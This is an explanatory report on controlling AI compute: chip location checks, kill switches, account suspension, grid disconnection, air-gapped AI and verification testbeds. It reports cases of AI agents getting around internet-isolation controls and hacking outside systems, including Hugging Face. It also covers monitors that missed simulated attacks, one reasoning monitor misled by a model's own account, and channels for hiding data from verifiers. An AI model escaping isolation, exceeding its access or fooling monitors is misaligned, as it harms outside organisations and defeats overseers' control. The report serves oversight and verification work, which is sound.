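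If 500 neoclouds all reported their chips in the right places for a year, a verifier couldn't tell from the reports alone whether none of them was smuggling or the smugglers had found a way to fake compliance. Physical inspections of a random sample could help distinguish the two cases, as could tests in which Nvidia or the government deliberately moved some chips and tried to hide it.

Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced AI chip, with a check before the chip could connect, according to Newsroom America. A chip that failed the check might not be usable at all, so a location report would be much harder to ignore, and owners would have a much stronger reason to attack the mechanism. The good behaviour of today's voluntary users would therefore be a poor guide to how well the mechanism would work under such a law.

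## Shutdown and isolation in real operation

Most real shutdowns of AI systems happen above the level of the chip. Cloud companies suspend customers, AI developers halt their own tests and training runs, and data centres disconnect from the electricity grid, sometimes without anyone deciding to disconnect them and with losses of load on the scale of thousands of megawatts. Some operators also run AI in environments that are supposed to have no internet access, but in 2026 several discovered that their environments were connected to the internet.

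### Suspending an account

A cloud provider controls the credentials a customer uses to start machines and send them work. It can revoke those credentials and stop whatever that customer is running, without special hardware and without affecting other customers.

Software companies now sell finer controls for AI agents. One product described by Axios, Agent Kill Switch from Salesforce's MuleSoft, lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. It also blocks the credentials the agent needs for its task. MuleSoft says the halt works even if the agent tries to evade it, but this is a vendor's claim rather than a test result.

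Suspending an account stops only the work done under that account. If an agent has already placed software on somebody else's machines, that software may keep running. The provider also has to know that something is wrong and which account to suspend, and this step failed in the best documented incident of 2026.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out the response procedure that the company has since adopted:

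1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators.
2. The investigators examine the model's actions and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works) for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards.
3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system picking up something worrying. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert pages the safety, security and research teams.
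4. If those teams cannot conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

If the company meets both targets, the activity stops within about an hour of the first detection. The most important part of the rule is that people have to pause the run when they are unsure, so whoever wants it to continue has to justify that. Microsoft's guidance on AI incidents similarly calls for at least one containment action that staff can carry out within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, before anybody knows the cause.

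The monitoring covers tests and reinforcement learning in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra, a stronger model that OpenAI had not yet released, it covers all tool use. OpenAI says monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computation as the inference being monitored, so a company running such models on 10,000 chips would need about 2,000 more to monitor them.

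When OpenAI published its technical report on the incident on 26 August, people still had to stop tests themselves. The company was developing one tool to halt all its tests and another to end a test automatically if nobody responded to the alert. It eventually aims to make shutdown fully autonomous for severe problems.

### Would the alarm have come in time?

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the current monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. If so, an hour's delay would have been acceptable.

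The estimate is plausible, but it comes from replaying an incident whose outcome OpenAI already knew. For its investigation, the company also used hindsight to make its monitor better at recognising the kinds of behaviour that had occurred. If the deployed system shares those improvements, it should do well on this incident, so the result is a poor guide to its performance on future ones.

Anthropic tested its own monitors with 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times, according to Axios. The monitors caught only eight of the attacks every time and failed to catch half of them even once.

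An alarm also has to lead to a pause. OpenAI received several warnings before it understood what was happening. The breach of Hugging Face's production systems took place between 11 and 13 July.

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent with internet access it should not have had | The leaders who later handled the July response did not grasp the significance |
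| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity | On-call staff traced it to a hacking test and advised that stopping the test was not required |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of an internal service | Staff took the service offline and fixed known weaknesses; testing resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials | Staff began stopping the tests and opened a wider investigation |

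Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The alert of 27 June is the most instructive, because it came two weeks before the breach and reached people who could have stopped the run. They correctly identified the source as a hacking test, which may have reassured them because such tests are meant to resemble real attacks.

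The 30-minute rule might not have changed their decision. It requires a pause unless responders can show that the alarm is false, and they might have accepted "it is only a test" as sufficient. OpenAI says it is writing clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who can stop a run or approve its restart, which may matter more than the time limit.

The shutdown that helped Hugging Face overcome an attack by OpenAI's AI agents seems to have been accidental. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face succeeded only because many of the agents ceased to exist. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated independently. They could not establish why the agents ceased to exist, but thought OpenAI had probably ended their tests without realising what the agents were doing. Fortune's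 *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened.

If METR and Redwood are right, ending a run on the developer's own machines stops the agents in it. The company did not have to find the hardware or take control of it from anyone, but it did not know there was anything to stop.

### Stopping on purpose

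OpenAI then carried out a deliberate and much larger shutdown. Immediately after the incident, it paused the use of its leading models in research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

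This pause is good evidence that a leading developer can stop its own training and later restart it. OpenAI reports great cost and long delays to its research. But it chose when to pause, kept control of every chip and met no resistance from the systems it was pausing, so the pause resembled planned maintenance more than an emergency.

OpenAI also planned to release Astra with monitors that stop suspicious tasks automatically. In ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent, the customer may be able to review the action and continue. For customers who connect their own software to the model, the task simply stops. The company warns that the monitors will sometimes stop legitimate work, including long tasks not obviously related to cybersecurity, but it gives no rate for these errors. That rate would be extremely useful to anyone designing an automatic shutdown, and a service with so many users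 should be able to measure it quickly.

### Cutting the power

A data centre's operator can cut its power at a breaker. Some governments now want grid operators to be able to do the same, because they are concerned about blackouts, not AI. The leading example is Texas Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025. The Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) describes two separate powers relevant to shutdown.

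The first applies to most customers that connect directly to the high-voltage transmission network after 31 December 2025. Before connecting such a customer, the utility must have a protocol, and any necessary equipment, for cutting the customer's load during "firm load shed", when the grid operator orders blackouts because supply has run short. Some critical industrial customers and natural gas facilities are exempt.

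The second applies to new or expanded sites above 75 megawatts, or above a lower threshold if the state's utility commission sets one. If such a site has backup generators, the state's main grid operator, ERCOT, can have it ordered either to run on them or to use less power, but only after ERCOT has used almost all the reserves it can buy on the market.

The second power would not stop an AI system, because a site that switches to its generators leaves the grid with every chip still running. Even the first power cuts only the site's outside electricity supply.

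Texas regulators went further with one data centre. Utility Dive reports that an order of 23 July 2026 requires it to be able to shed its full load within 30 minutes in a grid emergency, through a physical breaker if necessary. According to the law firm White & Case, the commission held that the needs of the grid override concerns about the data centre's hardware. The requirement does not demonstrate that a site full of working AI chips can do this.

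### Why an abrupt shutdown can disturb the grid

Power stations must produce almost exactly as much electricity as customers use at each moment. If a large customer suddenly stops drawing power, the generators have more power than they can deliver and speed up, which raises the frequency of the alternating current above the North American standard of 60 hertz (cycles per second). The voltage also rises because less power is flowing through the lines. Operators must quickly turn generators down, but some may already be running at their minimum output, according to Power Magazine.

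This happened on 10 July 2024, when equipment failed on a transmission line in the eastern United States. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the continent's grids, reconstructs the event in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. Automatic equipment kept trying to restore the line, causing six voltage dips over 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds.

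About 1,500 megawatts of data-centre load then dropped off the grid. The data centres' own protective equipment had switched them to backup power, as designed, without the utility disconnecting anyone. Much of this equipment counted the dips, typically switching a site to backup after three within a minute and keeping it there until someone switched it back by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts dropped off at that moment and stayed off for hours.

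The grid withstood the loss. Its frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and returned to normal in about four minutes, and operators switched off some equipment that had been supporting the voltage. NERC was concerned that nobody had planned for a loss of this kind and that such losses would grow as companies built more data centres.

On 22 July 2026, PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, lost about 3,800 megawatts of data-centre load in Virginia after a line failure. It was the largest such event in PJM's history. The first wave of disconnections raised the voltage, which caused a second wave of about 1,100 megawatts to disconnect. PJM brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes; the standard allows 30.

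Both events show why shutting down one site is easy and shutting down a region is not. On Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, a site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts. PJM's total load that morning was about 100,000 megawatts, so such a site would have accounted for

10 ÷ 100,000 = 0.01 per cent.

The grid would hardly register its loss. The July event was equivalent to 380 of these sites leaving almost together.

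An authority stopping many sites could reduce the disturbance by spreading the shutdown over time. Disconnecting 3,800 megawatts over half an hour, or about 127 megawatts a minute, would give grid operators a chance to turn down generators in step. In an emergency, though, that half hour might be when stopping the sites matters most.

The same problem would arise if the authority stopped the chips themselves instead of opening the breakers. An H100 uses about a kilowatt, including cooling. If the operating licences of a million H100s expired in the same second, demand could fall by up to 1,000 megawatts, or somewhat less because idle equipment still uses power. An issuer could avoid this by staggering the expiry dates, but published licence designs focus on security and contain little about the grid.

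NERC warns that bringing large loads back too quickly can also upset the grid's balance, and wants grid operators to agree with big customers on how fast they may reconnect.

Regulators are trying to make accidental disconnections rarer. In May 2026, NERC issued an alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*, with "Essential Actions" for the power industry. Federal regulators then ordered NERC to submit the first enforceable standards for computational loads by 31 December 2026, though PJM does not expect the rules on staying connected through brief faults until 2027. Texas has already adopted its own standards. E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* reports that data centres there must stay connected through temporary disturbances or risk being ordered off the grid, and that technology companies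 put the cost in the billions of dollars.

A data centre in Texas may therefore have to stay connected more reliably during grid faults while also being easier to disconnect on order. The two requirements are compatible, but engineers will have to make sure that equipment designed to ride through a fault still disconnects when ordered to.

### AI on isolated government networks

Some AI services already run without an internet connection. In May 2024 Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 on a cloud isolated from the public internet, for use by US intelligence agencies. The model could read the agencies' files but did not learn from them.

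That shows that a large model can answer questions inside an air gap. But it is limited evidence about containment, because Microsoft built the isolation to protect secrets from outsiders and GPT-4 was far less capable than the models of 2026. Microsoft's public account at the time described what the service could do but gave no figures for how often it broke down or how long a security fix took to get inside, the two things an operator considering the same arrangement would most want to know.

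A service like this should be easier to maintain than a research laboratory. An unchanging model needs only occasional updates, and staff can inspect each one before carrying it in. Researchers, however, constantly need new software. OpenAI tried to provide it safely by having its test machines fetch it from a shared internal service instead of the internet, but that service became the weak point in the machines' isolation.

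### Isolation that failed

OpenAI's was the only main 2026 failure in which models broke through a working barrier. The company says it had tested and validated the environment, but the models found weaknesses that nobody knew about. It has since decided to put two independent layers of network controls around its riskiest work, so that the failure of one layer should not be enough to let a model out.

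In other cases, the barrier was missing. After OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs for signs that its Claude models had reached the internet when they should not have. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in which a model gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems. In September, Anthropic added a fourth, from January 2026. All four happened in hacking tests built by Irregular, an outside partner.

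The first failure was in **configuration**. Claude's instructions described its environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with its partner, and neither company noticed until July. Checking every route to the internet before testing would probably have exposed the mistake.

**Detection** then failed for months. The logs were complete enough for Anthropic to reconstruct what each model had done, but nobody was monitoring them in real time. Individual runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so even a slow monitor could have caught some of them before they finished. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything either.

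The records were also hard to search. Anthropic's first scan missed a set of runs with internet access, which included the fourth incident. That incident was discovered only when staff were gathering records to share with METR. The company then searched about 481 million records, using an automatic filter to select 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The difficulty is sobering for anyone who hopes to police AI through activity logs, because the operator was honest, owned the logs and was looking for something specific.

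**Response** was the part that worked. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day the review began. It identified the first three incidents the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July.

Anthropic also replayed the three main incidents to see whether its current safeguards would have caught them. Its new live monitors reliably did, but a second kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the most worrying case. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was taking place. An accurate log can therefore still mislead readers if it includes the model's own explanation of its actions.

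Meta disclosed a similar failure in August, when a model under development hacked an outside system after an independent testing company misconfigured its internet access, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The UK AI Security Institute reported a different kind of case that month. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), so the failure was in the model's behaviour rather than in its isolation.

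An outside company had set up the tests in both misconfiguration cases. This gives developers a practical reason to check a contractor's isolation themselves, and verifiers a reason not to accept a certificate of isolation from a party that has never tried to get a signal out.

### How much an incident can prove

The single incident in July 2026 is enough to refute the claim that a validated test environment at a leading company will reliably contain the company's own models.

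Incidents are much less useful for showing how often something happens. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The isolation may have failed more often than that, because the connection may have been open in many other runs in which Claude never used it. The cluster of disclosures in July and August also doesn't mean that isolation got worse that summer, because companies can report only the incidents they have looked for. Anthropic found its cases because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look, and one of them was by then six months old.

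The successful shutdowns need the same caution, because neither tested whether people could stop a system that was trying to prevent its own shutdown or one that had already spread to other people's computers. Anthropic found no sign that its models had tried to evade oversight, so stopping them only meant ending a program. OpenAI's agents were running on machines that OpenAI controlled.

The grid events are more useful because they were large, unplanned and closely measured. Backup power kept the data centres running each time, but neither event shows how long the generators would run if an authority cut grid power and also blocked fuel deliveries.

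### The AI Kill Switch Act

The draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on Congressman Lieu's website is dated 13 July. Lieu introduced the bill ten days later, so its details may have changed slightly.

The draft covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. A company falls under it if it offers such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year. Companies would have to maintain the technical ability to:

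- stop the system from answering requests;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use that pose a risk;
- shut the system down.

The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. All of these measures act on the AI service, and the draft does not require locks on chips or a way to disconnect a data centre.

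If the Secretary determined that a "covered incident" had occurred, the government could order the company to use these controls. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

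Covered incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring system, loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. The definition excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing".

The exclusion makes sense for experiments in which researchers deliberately provoke bad behaviour. But the Hugging Face breach, which gave the bill its urgency, began in a structured test, as did all four of Anthropic's incidents. Lawyers could argue that a model attacking a real company is no longer inside the test, since the draft defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. It would be better to settle this in the bill's text than during an emergency. The draft is also written around systems that companies offer to others, while the model mainly responsible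 for the breach was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

The draft does not call for drills. The government would order a shutdown, receive the company's confirmation, and only then check the shutdown by audit, telemetry or inspection, so the first full test of a company's switch could be a real emergency. The draft also excuses a technical defect that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering it, but a company that never tests its switch may not discover the defect until it has to use the switch.

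A company could run regular drills on a test cluster without shutting down a service with millions of users. It could stop the cluster without warning its operators, time each step from the alert until the last process stops, and report the result. If OpenAI had done this before June, it might have found that its staff were unsure when to stop a run.

The U.S. House of Representatives lists the bill as H.R. 9917, introduced on 23 July 2026. Two weeks later, Rep. Ted Lieu said Congress had to get it "across the finish line this year" (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026), and he was still pressing for its passage in late November. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

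## Engineering tests that remain to be done

OpenAI and Anthropic discovered the weak points in the isolation of their models only after models had reached other organisations' systems. Researchers working on hardware safeguards want to find such weaknesses earlier, and have published several lists of what engineers still need to build, measure and attack.

### The open problems

The most systematic list is in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which draws on 18 expert interviews as well as earlier research. Baker and colleagues sort the problems by where a verifier would get the evidence:

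- **Inside the chip.** Even if the system software is genuine, a verifier needs a way to establish which program, model and data a chip is using, because the operator may have disguised them. Engineers must also be able to scan a finished chip and check that its circuits match the agreed design. Chip makers would then have to adopt open, thoroughly vetted security features.
- **On the cables.** Somebody must design suitable network taps or find existing ones, and build small computing clusters that both sides can secure. Researchers also need a method for showing, from the traffic between chips, that a cluster did only the declared work.
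- **Around the hardware.** Researchers need to predict how efficiently a job should run and how much power it should draw, so that sensor readings mean something. They also need tests for code and data designed to fool a partial recomputation, and tamper-proof enclosures for whole servers.

Baker and colleagues sketch a plausible answer to every implementation problem they identified, but they expect operators to be able to get around the technical measures until there is substantial progress on those problems. They look to funding, pilot programmes and red teams for that progress. Whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies could provide some assurance sooner because they need little new technology. It is unclear how much, since that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

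The list sets no pass marks. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests some, for governments that want to hold back training while companies go on running finished models. It estimates that strict measures could probably buy at least a year if governments introduced them early enough, and gives three examples:

- a check that accounts for more than 95 per cent of a site's computation;
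- memory wipes every few minutes;
- recomputation that leaves less than 0.01 per cent of the output channel's capacity for hidden data.

These are one writer's estimates, but they are among the few published numbers against which anyone could judge a test.

### Amodo's progress report

The engineering firm Amodo Design, which ran the first memory-wiping tests, has graded the field in its *AI 2040 Plan A Verification SITREP*. Plan A is a proposal from the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to slow AI development together and check each other's compliance with network taps and recomputation. Amodo divides the engineering that this needs into 17 workstreams. Two projects that respond to the report, Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* and the open-source software *Fides*, between them give the grades of 12:

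| Grade | Workstreams |
| --- | --- |
| Active | Recomputation algorithms; workarounds for inference that does not repeat exactly |
| Uncertain | Memory wipes |
| Not on track | Security of the recomputation servers; reporting of results; assurance that taps are correctly installed; physical security and audits; monitors for hidden signals |
| Not started | New kinds of tap and bandwidth limits; fully reproducible inference software; reproducible network traffic; red-teaming of recomputation |

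*Fides* also gives totals for each grade, but they add up to 18 for 17 workstreams, so at least one of them is wrong.

The algorithms are more developed than nearly everything else needed to install them in a facility and trust the results. Cankaya's emulator can exactly reproduce an honest chip's results, but nobody has yet red-teamed a complete recomputation system by attacking it as a dishonest operator would, which is probably the most serious gap.

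Amodo competes for funding in this field and is building the approach it grades, so it has reasons both to stress how much work remains and to make the approach look promising. The grades look credible on balance, because Lucid Computing repeats them and Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, cites the same gaps as an argument against the whole plan.

The author of *Fides* has tried to fill some of them with software alone. In one demonstration, a simulated device slips a single training step into work that it declares as inference. Each round of random checks has about a 46 per cent chance of catching it, so after ten rounds the chance is

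1 − (1 − 0.46)¹⁰ ≈ 99.8 per cent.

*Fides* uses real cryptography but simulates the chip activity, and the same project wrote both the cheat and the check meant to detect it. Six of the 17 workstreams are entirely physical, so no software project can do them.

### The missing tests, mechanism by mechanism

The table sets out the main tests that published work calls for. Where it gives no pass mark, the sources do not supply one.

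| Mechanism | Open question | Proposed work | Result that would count as success | Who is doing it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip off-switch | Does it stop chips reliably, and only when it should? | Build a proof of concept | None published | No known project |
| Guarantee processor | How much does it slow the AI chip? | Measure it on working hardware | None published | Early prototypes only |
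| Tamper-proof enclosure | Can a state open it unnoticed? | Design, manufacture and red-team one | None published | No known project for whole servers |
| Isolated, monitored site | How much data can still leak out? | Build and red-team a prototype | A few kilobits per second at most | Monitors for hidden signals are not on track |
| Network taps | Can engineers add them without disrupting the cluster? | Start with a demonstration on inference | None published | Amodo |
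| Recomputation | Does it withstand a dishonest operator? | Red-team a complete system | Less than 0.01% of capacity left for hidden data | Amodo is building a pilot; red-teaming has not started |
| Memory wipes | Can they be fast and complete? | Test more hardware, including disks | A wipe every few minutes | Amodo |
| Power sensing | How accurately does power show computation? | Compare estimates with H100 benchmarks | At most 10% error | Lucid Computing |
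| Location check | Does anyone notice when a chip moves? | Red-team it on working servers | Detection of an unauthorised move | Lucid Computing |
| Workload detection | How often does it raise false alarms, and can operators evade it? | Test against deliberate evasion | None agreed | Several groups, on up to eight chips |

Politicians talk about remote shutdown more than any other mechanism, but its hardware version has the least testing under way. Neither Amodo's 17 workstreams nor the claims Lucid is testing involve switching off a chip. Ansari found no working prototype in April 2026, although Petrie had thought a firmware proof of concept would take only three months. An outside team would need access to the chip's firmware, so in practice Nvidia or another chip maker would have to take part.

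IAPS considers today's AI hardware poorly defended against side-channel attacks, but says independent researchers find the hardware hard to study because manufacturers do not publish their chip designs.

For isolation, MIRI has at least supplied a number to test against. It would first test the routes that could carry a lot of data without specially hidden equipment, namely stray radio signals from ordinary components and signals on power cables. MIRI also wants critics to attack its wider verification design on paper before anyone tests it in a laboratory, which is sensible because mistakes are much easier to fix at that stage. No red team has tested RAND's isolated sites either.

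Taps raise more ordinary engineering questions. nacicankaya asks whether the light in a fibre needs amplifying after a splitter diverts some of it, how to sample data that a cable spreads across several fibres, and whether manufacturers could produce enough taps and optical switches in time. An inference-only demonstration would be easiest to start with. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes such a pilot, combining network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips.

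The parts for a small demonstration are already on sale. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a choice between programmable network cards, which are easier to experiment with, and reconfigurable chips, which are more secure. A demonstration on network cards could show that the method works on real traffic, but a red team would learn more from attacking a version built on reconfigurable chips.

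The 0.01 per cent target for recomputation is demanding. A token from a vocabulary of 200,000 can carry at most about 17.6 bits. If the target refers to a share of that maximum, it allows

17.6 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0018 bits per token.

The approximate checks described earlier leave about 0.1 bits, roughly 57 times the allowed amount. A system would therefore need exact or nearly exact recomputation to pass.

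### What the first memory wipes showed

Memory wipes have the most detailed published measurements of any mechanism on this list. Dorey's *Memory Wipes* describes Amodo's test of filling a server's memory with random data. Sending enough data to fill a rack with 500 terabytes of storage would take two to three hours over a fast link, so Amodo has the server generate the data itself from a short starting value.

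The server calculates each piece of data by hashing earlier pieces, so it cannot produce one without first producing those it depends on. When the verifier asks for a piece, the server must answer within a time limit. An honest server only has to look the piece up. A server that had thrown the data away to make room for something else would have to recalculate it, and Amodo sets the difficulty so that this takes too long. With a limit of one millisecond, the test server's main processor could calculate

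40.9 million hashes per second × 0.001 seconds = 40,900 hashes.

Amodo therefore uses a structure in which every missing piece takes at least 65,536 hashes to recover.

The team first tried the method on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, and wiped more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of working memory. It then measured the speed on a server with H200 chips. Scaling those results up gives about 43 minutes for one tray of a newer Nvidia GB200 system without its disks, and about 24 hours with them. The disks would add so much time because the drive that Amodo tested slowed to 160 megabytes a second once its fast cache was full.

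A 43-minute wipe once a day would take 3 per cent of a machine's time, which an operator might accept. An hourly wipe would leave only 17 minutes of each hour for work, so the target of a wipe every few minutes is far out of reach for now. Dorey plans to try writing to several disks in parallel, wiping only part of each system at a time, and moving storage out of the servers. Network switches also have memory that would need to be wiped, and Amodo has not yet published how long the verifier's questions would take.

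The 43-minute figure corrects Amodo's original analysis, which left out part of a security requirement. Amodo published both its method and its mistake, so outsiders can have somewhat more confidence in the team, but no second team has yet repeated the measurement.

### Lucid Computing's testbed

The most ambitious test under way is at a government-funded research institute in Europe. Lucid Computing, a startup that sells verification technology, is fitting its equipment to two servers there, each with eight H100 chips. The institute runs ordinary research work on them while its own red team tries to defeat the equipment. Lucid has chosen three claims to test:

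- **Where the computing happens.** Each server gets an identity tied to its hardware, which auditors can check against its physical location.
- **How the chips are used.** The operator signs a description of each job, and the system compares it with telemetry.
- **Which model is loaded.** The trusted execution environments in the server's main processor and AI chips attest to the model.

A small added board starts up before the rest of the server, checks the firmware of the other components and signs the power readings. A programmable network card limits the server's traffic and records measurements of that traffic but not its contents. Another computer in the cluster compares this evidence with the signed job description and issues a receipt. Each receipt contains a hash of the one before, so nobody can change an old one without detection.

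The project's best feature is that the builder and the attacker are separate. The institute decides what to attack, and Lucid does not see the plan in advance. The two sides agree on publication rules before testing starts, and the institute's findings are published even if they are unflattering. The red team will examine threats including forged attestations, false power readings, hidden network routes, side channels and physical tampering. Physical tampering is the main threat to the claim about the loaded model, which relies on trusted execution environments.

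Lucid has set itself four targets:

- estimate computation from power with no more than 10 per cent error, measured against H100 benchmarks;
- detect an unauthorised change in the chips' location;
- detect network traffic above the approved limits;
- fix every security flaw rated high or critical that the tests uncover.

The 10 per cent target allows large absolute errors on large clusters. On 16 chips, a 10 per cent error represents the work of 1.6 chips, but on 100,000 it represents the work of 10,000. At the rate in Shavit's example, 10,000 chips could complete a training run of about 10²⁵ operations in 12 days. The target is also twice the 5 per cent of unexplained computation that *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* would tolerate. Accuracy on benchmarks is also weak evidence of how well the power estimate would work against an operator who deliberately chooses work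 with a misleading power draw. Kimpson and colleagues found that such work could make a power meter almost useless as a limit. The comparison with the signed job description will have to catch what the power estimate misses.

The last target depends on how hard the red team looks, since a lazy search would find few flaws to fix. The institute's independence helps, but Lucid chose the claims and the pass marks, and a good result would help it sell its products.

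The project is due to last 18 months. By the end, Lucid Computing wants to publish a design that others can copy, along with the red team's methods and results. Lucid says that "this is not a treaty-grade verification stack". It acknowledges that nobody has worked out how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips, that the testbed will provide no information about undeclared hardware, and that the project will measure side channels but not eliminate them.

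Amodo Design describes the testbed as already operating, but in its announcement Lucid presents the project as just starting and asks AI companies and governments which claims to attack first. The testbed is a good plan for producing evidence, but no results had appeared by early December 2026.

### How many devices an inspector must check

Taps, enclosures and sensors all need inspections to confirm that nobody has tampered with them. No inspector can open every server, so inspectors would check a random sample. If a fraction *p* of the devices has a flaw and an inspector checks *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one flaw is

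*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose an inspector checks 299 randomly chosen devices and finds nothing wrong. If 1 per cent of all the devices were flawed, the chance of such a clean result would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5 per cent. The inspector can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent are flawed. The size of the site hardly matters. Stricter guarantees need many more checks:

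| Share of flawed devices to rule out | Clean checks needed for 95% confidence |
| --- | --- |
| 10% or more | 29 |
| 5% or more | 59 |
| 1% or more | 299 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 |

MIRI, which gives the formula, says its main assumption is that every check finds a flaw if there is one. If inspectors missed half the flaws, they would need 598 clean checks instead of 299. If a state could hide a component so well that inspectors always missed it, no number of checks would help. Nobody has measured how often inspectors miss hidden hardware in an AI server.

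Taking racks apart is also expensive. Finding no flaws in ten dismantled racks would only rule out flaws in about 26 per cent or more of the total, while dismantling 299 racks would destroy about $1.2 billion of hardware. MIRI would therefore check most of the equipment from the outside, which is cheap, and take apart only a few pieces. Inspectors could measure how much signal escapes from an enclosure, or compare X-rays of a component with those of a known good one.

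Ten teardowns would have about a 65 per cent chance of exposing an operator that had tampered with a tenth of its racks. That may still be enough to deter a government that fears exposure, but it is far from proof that a site is clean.

By the same formula, a small testbed can reveal little about accidental faults. If Lucid's 16 chips ran for the full 18 months, they would accumulate about 8,800 chip-days. Even with no false alarms in that time, the true rate could be as high as one per 2,900 chip-days. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would have about 34 false alarms a day. Two servers are enough for the red team to find ways to cheat, but measuring rare faults takes a much larger fleet.

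### Whether the results can come in time

Ansari cites an estimate that mechanisms inside the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to reach wide use. If work began in January 2027, the first ones would be ready between mid-2028 and early 2031, and they would be in wide use between mid-2032 and early 2035. Ansari adds that governments can require such features only while a few companies make nearly all the leading chips, and that this period may last only about as long as development takes.

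In November 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reported that all its contributors thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. If they are right, locks and meters inside chips will come too late to control how companies develop those systems. But the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Dwarkesh Patel published the same month. That would leave time for even the slowest chip programme. Governments cannot know which forecast is right, so they have good reason to start the long projects now without depending on them.

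Many researchers think that adding separate devices to existing data centres would avoid most of the wait. MIRI made quick retrofitting a requirement of the verification system it proposed in June 2026. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack and colleagues (2025) thought that purpose-built devices could make rules for data centres verifiable within a few years, given a serious effort. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the plan's monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare.

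This is persuasive for the chips themselves, because engineers can change an external device after a failed test without waiting for a new chip. But the external devices need testing too, and Lucid's 18-month effort will cover only 16 chips. The retrofits under development would also mostly monitor and record what chips do. They might help an inspector verify compliance with a treaty by 2029 without making remote shutdown possible any sooner.

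Installation could take longer than development. Friedman objects that Plan A would cover about 99 per cent of the world's AI computing power roughly three years after starting from immature prototypes. By Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million leading chips, that is about 20 million chips. If engineers had to modify every eight-chip server, as Lucid does, they would have to modify 2.5 million servers, or almost 2,300 a day for three years. Taps around units of 256 chips would need about 78,000 installations, or 71 a day. The second rate looks manageable for an industry that builds data centres quickly, provided that an inspector does not have to watch every cable being installed. According to Lucid, the hardest parts of scaling up are the number of devices and making sure that each is installed correctly.

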